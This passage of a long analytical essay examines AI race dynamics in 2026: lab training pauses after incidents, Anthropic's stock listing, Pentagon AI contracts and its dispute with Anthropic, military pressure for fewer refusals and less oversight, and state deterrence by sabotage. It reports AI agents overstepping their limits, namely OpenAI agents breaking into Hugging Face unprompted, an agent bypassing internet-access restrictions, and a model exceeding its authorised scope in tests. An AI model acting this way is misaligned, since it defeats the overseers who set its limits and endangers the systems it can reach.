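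This is close to the race model with open knowledge, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It is also the most direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, and it happened at a company whose founders started it for the sake of safety. The change does not show that Anthropic did less safety work afterwards, or that it would have kept its old promise to stop when that became difficult. The new policy also requires risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine, and METR criticised them in May and again after August.

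### Pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced on 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework, though only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The pause did not keep OpenAI's most capable model off the market for long.

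Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a narrower halt, in which the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. It still finished training two new models between August and October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. These interruptions did not prevent the doubling in pace that METR estimated, so a company can pause its riskier work and still speed up overall.

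OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and a research agent needs tools to write code and start experiments. If OpenAI applied the pause as written, it stopped much of the internal deployment that recursive self-improvement depends on. None of the year's other pauses came as close to interrupting that process, in which people at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

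All three pauses followed incidents. They show that a leading company will stop valuable work when a problem is obvious and embarrassing, which counts against the idea that competition rules out all restraint. They cannot show that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused harm, and a hard takeoff might not give an obvious warning in time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause. Mowshowitz thinks it is now clearly the best model available and expects it to bring Anthropic a strong fourth quarter. The timing does not prove that OpenAI lost its lead by pausing, because Anthropic had presumably prepared the release well in advance. But managers who are considering a pause will remember that a competitor released a new model during the last one.

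### Models held back from release

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so it is hard to tell whether the company acted out of concern for the public or for its product.

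Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He offered this as a reason why the industry did not need to slow down together (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The delay supports his claim that a company can act alone, but he had an interest in making it, and one company's delay is weak evidence about how all of them would behave in a close race.

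Holding back a release protects the public from a model's misuse, but the company can still use the model in its own research, where it could contribute to a takeoff. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Meta slowed the loop without knowing what the companies did with these models internally. Mowshowitz was already expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra soon after Anthropic filed its prospectus.

### Calls to slow down together

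On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. He said recent advances had come mainly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work within each company, that the industry coordinate its speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also supported a slowdown, and at the end of September several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

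These leaders asked for a collective slowdown because none of them wanted to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic confirmed in its prospectus that it will not pace its own development unless the rest of the industry does the same. A company caught in either of Conitzer's dangerous games would behave this way even if it sincerely wanted to slow down, so this condition doesn't prove that the essay was empty, though critics can take it that way.

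If the companies are in a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back as long as it can be sure that the others will, so evaluators who can confirm what the others are doing might be enough to keep them all cautious. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, so confirmation would have to come with penalties. The companies' public statements fit a stag hunt, but a company that intended to cheat would have reason to make the same statements.

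In the race model, evaluators who tell companies exactly how close their rivals are could make them more willing to take risks. Evaluators could avoid some of this by reporting whether a company has kept its promises without revealing how capable its models are. But the public would then have to rely on the evaluators' judgement, as readers of METR's redacted report already do.

The record since September does not show a slowdown. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a whole year, so it could miss a change in the last six weeks of that year. The companies had also not agreed on any common limit. The essay is evidence that Amodei recognised the problem and was willing to say so just before his company's stock market listing, when investors might have preferred to hear only about growth.

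### The stock market listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the first frontier AI company to do so. The share sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion, a record for a stock market debut, and the shares finished the day 17% above their offer price. OpenAI may follow in 2027.

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to make the company hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, whatever the size of their investment. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Los Angeles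 Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public investors must trust the founders to do the right thing. The arrangement would protect the founders whether they wanted to slow down or race. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is designed to oversee AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The share price can still put pressure on the founders. The offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying for substantial future growth. The founders' combined stake was worth about $150 billion, and many employees became rich on paper. A fall in the price would make it harder to attract staff and raise money. Anthropic has also signalled that it may borrow, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Amodei as hoping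 for an investment-grade credit rating, which goes to companies with dependable income. Seeking that rating might encourage steady management, but it would also make withdrawing a successful product more costly.

Some of the largest investors also gain when Anthropic buys more compute. The $26 billion private placement went to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. Index funds, which buy shares automatically to track the market, may take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to one estimate. A worrying safety report is unlikely to make them sell.

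Investors bought Anthropic's shares after reading that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and two weeks after METR published its findings. Their estimates of the company's value had fallen in the weeks before the sale, but The Paypers links those falls to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a drop in the wider market. The listing is evidence that warnings of catastrophe did not stop investors from financing the work. One day of trading cannot show whether public ownership will make Anthropic less careful. A better test would be whether it delays a profitable model when it is short of revenue and a rival is about to overtake it.

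## Could a defence contractor or a military laboratory start a takeoff?

A takeoff needs a model that can do AI research, compute on the largest scale, and researchers who can tell a good result from a misleading one. A few companies have all three, and whether a defence contractor could start a takeoff depends on whether it is one of them. The armed forces mostly buy what those companies make. The Pentagon asked Congress this year for $46 billion to build AI infrastructure and may not get most of it, while Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares.

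### Arms makers and defence technology firms

Traditional arms makers are used to working in secret but have little else that a takeoff requires. Lockheed Martin, the largest of them, spent about $1.6 billion of its own money on all its research in 2024, when a single pre-training run was already heading towards $1 billion. The company adapts models that others have trained. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, to American defence contractors, and said Lockheed Martin was already using them for tasks such as writing code.

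Anduril, which builds drones and other autonomous weapons, and Palantir, which sells software that combines data for commanders, are closer to the AI industry, but neither trains frontier models. Anduril agreed in December 2024 to use OpenAI's models in defences against drones. Claude runs on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites a Washington Post report that it was proposing targets for the American campaign in Iran. These newer firms are also small by military standards. The defence technology sector receives less than 1% of Pentagon contract spending, according to War on the Rocks' *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, though the article comes from a company that sells such software and wants more funding for it.

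AI can improve a weapon quickly without creating the kind of loop that leads to a takeoff. In 2020 a program from the small firm Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, after practising against other programs far more often than any person could. That practice did not make it any better at designing its own successor. An arms maker could gain a large advantage in one kind of combat this way and still depend on someone else for its next general model.

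### AI companies with Pentagon contracts

In June 2025, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to win a Pentagon agreement to build prototypes. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), listed four such awards in a 14 July announcement, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The agreements run for two years, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, and the companies were to build AI agents to work inside existing military systems. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists June 2027 as the latest end date for OpenAI's agreement.

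The news site The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of the contract documents. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes prototypes for fighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decisions, and a clause in all four agreements that lets the companies and the military exchange data. One of the contracts covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. A draft asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract leaves it out.

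These sums are too small to pay for a takeoff. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so its two-year agreement is worth at most a little more than one day's revenue. OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command is worth $3.5 million, according to the independent journalist Jack Poulson. The companies fund their own loops with money from investors and commercial customers, and the military receives a share of the results.

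The military cannot easily do without that share. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the government designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued in March 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic. The dispute showed officials that a supplier could set conditions on a system already in use during a war. It may be one reason they now talk about "sovereign" AI, meaning systems the government controls.

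### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became both a defence contractor and an AI developer in February 2026, when it bought his AI company, xAI. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX acquires xAI in bid to build space data centers*, a Reuters report, valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and noted that SpaceX held billions of dollars in contracts with NASA, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. The merged company went public in June. By 30 November it was worth about $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Weigh Potential All-Stock Merger* (2026).

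SpaceX is therefore the clearest example of a large defence contractor that could start a takeoff by itself. It has its own models and researchers, and so much compute that it rents some to Anthropic. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX as much in 15 months as the Pentagon requested for its entire AI infrastructure plan. When SpaceX and xAI merged, xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, and revenue from SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service offered a way to cover the loss.

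Renting machines to a rival may also be a sign of weakness, since a company that expected its own research to accelerate soon would have reason to keep them. SpaceX may have more hardware than its researchers can use well, or it may expect to earn more from rent than from a better model of its own.

Musk owns 11% of the company's shares but has most of the votes, according to *A SpaceX-Tesla megamerger could benefit both companies and Elon Musk's personal fortune* (Condon, 2026). Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, puts Musk's share of the votes at 84%. Musk could therefore order the company to hurry or to stop. He supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so he might not choose to hurry. His companies are also discussing a merger with Tesla, which makes cars and humanoid robots, but had not reached an agreement by the end of November.

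Military work seems to have had little to do with the purchase. Musk justified it by arguing that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI, a forecast that also helps SpaceX's launch business. A takeoff at SpaceX would probably come from the same commercial race as one at Anthropic or OpenAI. But the Pentagon would already depend on SpaceX to reach orbit, so officials might find it harder to confront than the other two companies.

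### The Pentagon's own compute

The Pentagon does not now have the hardware to train a frontier model. In its April request to Congress, the Department of War described its AI hardware as fragmented, disconnected clusters of chips, bought as the need arose (*Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). The $46 billion would replace them with government-owned data centres, some capacity that contractors own and operate, and small computing units for use near the battlefield. The plan also mentions a "strategic training core", which could mean anything from adapting existing models to training new ones.

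The request was a large change. For the previous year the Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, and only $200 million of that was specifically for AI and automation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. It is still small beside what companies spend:

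| Spending | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon prototype agreement | up to $0.2 billion | two years |
| Pentagon request for AI infrastructure | $46 billion | several years |
| Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute | $71 billion | twelve months after September 2026 |
| Investment planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $725 billion | 2026 |

Tom's Hardware published the last figure after the companies reported their first-quarter results. It includes some spending on buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Even so, at that rate the four companies would spend as much as the Pentagon's $46 billion in a little over three weeks.

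The state could afford to compete if it gave up other things, since the Pentagon's total request for 2027 is $1.45 trillion, twice what the four companies planned to invest. But Congress has shown little interest. The administration asked for the AI money in a separate $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026) reports that House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence instead. The Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's spending bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, with priority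 for missile defence, drones and munitions. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

Private companies may soon own some very large data centres on military land, so a takeoff that used them would not be an army project even though it happened on an army base. The investment firm Carlyle plans to build one at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027, and the data centre company CyrusOne plans another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029, according to XYZ's Polish article *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI*.

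The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, the office's mission has not changed. It runs data and targeting systems and gives troops access to commercial models, so the new name is not evidence that the Pentagon is trying to build superhuman AI.

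### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all mental tasks. It wanted Congress to let officials sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give the industry priority for supplies. It did not propose that government scientists do the work. Such a programme would resemble the present contracts, but it would be much larger and aim to produce a frontier model.

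The comparison with the atomic bomb is limited because a state project today would have to redirect an effort that already exists. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and no company was going to build the bomb without it. The four technology companies plan to invest around twenty times the inflation-adjusted amount in one year, for their own reasons.

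The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, also runs the Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and national security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. The laboratories have excellent scientists and some of the world's fastest computers, but they too rely on the companies for general models. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Genesis is meant to automate science rather than AI development, but it could improve chips and algorithms and so contribute to a self-improvement loop elsewhere.

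*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that justifies a race between states the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think the first country to automate AI research would quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that country could control what it built. People who expect humans to lose control of superhuman AI largely agree about the speed, so they think a state race would bring the disaster sooner. A third group expects AI to change the economy but not to let one country defeat all the others, in which case a state project would buy useful technology at a very high price.

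In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the dominance doctrine undermines itself. If superhuman AI did bring a decisive advantage, a rival that saw itself losing the race might go to war to avoid defeat, and the winner might lose control of its AI anyway. They see the contest between states as a problem of trust, like Conitzer's stag hunt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because they expected China to sabotage it before it succeeded. Both objections depend on rivals believing in the danger. A government that thought AI was an ordinary technology would have no reason to attack, but also little reason to race.

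A state project could also be safer than the present race. It could protect a model's weights better than companies do and remove the commercial pressure to release products, which is partly why Aschenbrenner expected one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging the leading companies would reduce the enmity between them. These benefits would be greatest if no foreign rival were close behind, but a government would be most likely to start the project when a rival was close.

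### China

There is little public evidence about China's military AI, but the most advanced publicly known Chinese models also come from companies. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective. As in the United States, the armed forces appear to adapt what companies release. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. That model was old and small, so its use is weak evidence of what the army can do now.

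The Chinese state could probably take over a company's work faster than the US government could. Its 2017 AI strategy calls for civilian and military developers to share their results, and its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. China has apparently not merged its leading AI companies. American export limits on advanced chips would leave a merged Chinese project with less hardware than its rivals, so pooling hardware would be more valuable in China than in the United States. Outsiders could easily miss the early stages of such a merger.

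### Three routes from a company's model to a military takeoff

A contractor can adapt a company's model, as Palantir and Lockheed Martin do, but this doesn't make it part of the loop in which AI improves AI. When the developer trains a better model, the contractor's system improves too, but what the contractor learns about targeting doesn't help train the next one. A contractor with downloaded weights could try to run AI researchers of its own. It would start with a weaker model and far less compute, so even if the returns to research were high enough for its progress to accelerate, the frontier developers would also accelerate and stay ahead.

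A company can also run a classified version of its model, as OpenAI does. The copy on the military network still comes from the company's ordinary research, so the loop remains in the commercial part of the business. Data from military users may help improve the model, but probably much less than the coding and mathematics problems it already trains on. The full loop would move to classified networks only if the company also moved its research staff, its best internal models and a large share of its compute there. No company has publicly done this, and a $200 million agreement gives none of them a reason to. If Congress funds the Pentagon's planned training core, the loop might one day run there.

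Of the three routes, only a government takeover or a merger of the leading efforts would give the state control of the whole loop. Seizing a model's weights would not be enough. Anthropic finished three new models between July and October, so a seized copy would soon be out of date without the people and machines that produce its successors. Keeping the people could be difficult. The think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees might not get security clearances or want to work for the military.

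If officials merged the companies years in advance, the state could start a takeoff itself, with more compute than any single company has. If they waited for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, the takeoff would have started in a company, and the government would have to get staff security clearances, move data and settle who was in charge while the AI kept improving. In a hard takeoff, it would have at most a few months. The Pentagon took almost a year to get from its first prototype agreement with OpenAI to the eight agreements for its classified networks.

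## What does the pursuit of weapons advantage do to safety?

A government can affect how safely companies build AI without taking over the companies. Military officials decide which models to buy, how soon and on what terms. Unlike ordinary customers, they also fear that an enemy will get a better model first.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a trap that can catch states with no wish to attack each other. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state ends up less safe than before. The race between companies follows a similar logic, but states have no higher authority to enforce an agreement between them.

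Secrecy makes an arms race worse. Governments know about their own delays and failures but see only fragments of a rival's work, and officials usually fear underestimating an enemy more than overestimating one. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few and the United States was ahead, but the US government had already expanded its own missile programme.

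AI progress is harder to see than missiles, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the models inside are. Secrecy can also lead a government to underestimate its rival, as some Americans may have done with Chinese AI, but that mistake gives it no reason to hurry.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states compete over AI mainly to protect themselves, and worry about how much danger a frightened government would accept. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who thought the same way about AI might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of it. If two powers each accepted a 10% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would lose control would be 19%.

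Inspections could ease the fear if both sides only want to be safe, but they would do less if one side wants to dominate. American officials talk about dominance. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. He may have meant to encourage his own side, but cautious Chinese planners will probably assume the worst.

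### Speed as the measure of success

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not say whether he meant alignment as AI researchers use the word or agreement between offices, as officials often use it, but either way he was telling his staff to put speed first.

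The Pentagon's AI office is to deliver the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models. Seven flagship projects must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by law. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

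Defense One (2026) noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps with missions and wants them to guide funding. Those measures can show whether a tool works under ordinary conditions, but they reveal little about the rare failures that careful testing before deployment is supposed to find.

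Developers test their models before release, so the military already has some testing to build on when the 30 days begin. But a company that tests a model for public use is unlikely to have checked how it chooses targets from classified data.

The 30-day rule also favours suppliers that release new models often. A company that holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has nothing new to deliver. Pentagon contracts are too small to set a frontier developer's release schedule, so the rule probably puts more pressure on firms that depend on defence sales.

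### Fewer refusals

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and forbid other uses in their terms of service. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days and said the department must use models free of restrictions that could limit lawful military work.

OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's proposed clause on "minimal refusal rates", but *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Pentagon's request is well documented, but outsiders cannot tell whether the final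 contract included the clause.

Training a model to refuse fewer requests isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that won't summarise an intelligence report because it mentions explosives is no use to an analyst. But training that removes unnecessary refusals may also remove justified ones, and the developer is less likely to notice this when the model runs on a classified network.

### The dispute with Anthropic

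Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

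OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic in February (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had acted illegally. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them and had no reason to believe it would sabotage its model. She left the department free to choose another supplier but objected to officials using wider powers to punish the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

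On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this second law required a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge did. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

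According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals. The majority still found a risk, partly because the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations.

Every frontier developer trains limits into its models, so the Pentagon might use the same reasoning against almost any of them. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that Hegseth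 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on AI safety. A supplier that accepted the term might be able to keep its training unchanged.

The case was still open in late November. On 18 November, the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

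Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two bans in the court's account. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports the interview, the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Officials evidently trusted Claude enough for that, although they may have had no replacement ready.

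Anthropic still raised a record sum on the stock market two months after losing the appeal. A company with little commercial income would have found it much harder to refuse. The dispute had no direct bearing on a takeoff, because neither ban limits how far AI can automate AI research.

### More autonomy, less oversight

In July the US Army published a notice asking companies to propose AI agents for cyber operations, mainly offensive ones. Help Net Security reports that, under the requirements on the project's web page, an agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether the project has produced a working tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

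That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it. Commanders may have good reason to want agents that do not wait for approval, since a slow agent may be useless. But with less oversight, fewer people can notice when an agent goes beyond its orders.

At the end of September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to establish by 1 October 2027 with its own budget and authority to buy weapons. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that the command is meant to remove the oversight that autonomous weapons need. He is mostly judging a plan, since the Pentagon has released few details.

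Battlefield tests can reveal faults that a test range would miss. Ukraine's drone makers have improved their designs this way. But faults that testers could have found earlier harm soldiers and civilians, and a rare fault may go unnoticed through many missions.

### Who can spot a mistake

Secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice errors. During the Second World War, American physicists found that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. The army had not told the workers enough about the physics for them to see the danger. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, insisted that the staff had to know how the material behaved, and they then made the plant safer.

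Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports about six weeks after the attack, so other developers could learn from it. If agents in a classified programme did something similar, the military might tell no one outside, and another laboratory could repeat the mistake. METR's researchers would need security clearances to start the kind of review they did at Anthropic.

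Hegseth's January strategy has a classified annex of further AI projects, so outsiders don't know everything it covers. Outsiders also can't see all of the planning for future weapons. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, and named Elon Musk, the Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich to lead it under Michael. Musk and Luckey both run companies that could sell what the study recommends.

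The watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the Pentagon ignored the law that requires such committees to have a charter, open meetings and a balanced membership. On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not ruled on the lawsuit itself. The non-profit MITRE, which runs the study, invited outside submissions and says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts.

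Secrecy also has a safety benefit, because it makes a model's weights harder to steal. A rival that stole them would wipe out the lead that might have allowed the developer to slow down.

### The case for the Pentagon's demands

Commanders need weapons they can control. The appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for letting the government decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike but can't vote out a company that decides which lawful operations its software will support.

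No commander wants an AI system that pursues its own goals, so the armed forces and safety researchers want much the same thing when it comes to misaligned AI. But a low refusal rate can't show whether a system is reliably obedient or has only learned to look obedient.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires realistic testing, and it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the Army's proposed agents.

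The directive is department policy, not law, so it is easier to change. Hegseth did not mention it in the January strategy, but he told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, and his board can waive requirements that are not set by law. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive, though.

Slow procurement limits the effect of all this. The January strategy was the Pentagon's third plan in four years to accelerate AI, which suggests that the first two fell short. The military may not be able to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline. One former official told Turse that institutional inertia would hold back both Project Meridian and the new command. However, slow procurement delays only the military's use of AI, not the companies' own research.

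### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think fear could also restrain states, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state raced towards superhuman AI, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The idea is analogous to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because they expect to be destroyed in return.

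They describe a series of escalating responses, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state could try to protect its project by building it underground, but they estimate this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

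To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make clear in advance what they would do at each stage. States would also build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The paper predicts that the standoff would delay superhuman AI and give states a reason to develop ways of verifying each other's promises. The standoff is not meant to last for decades.

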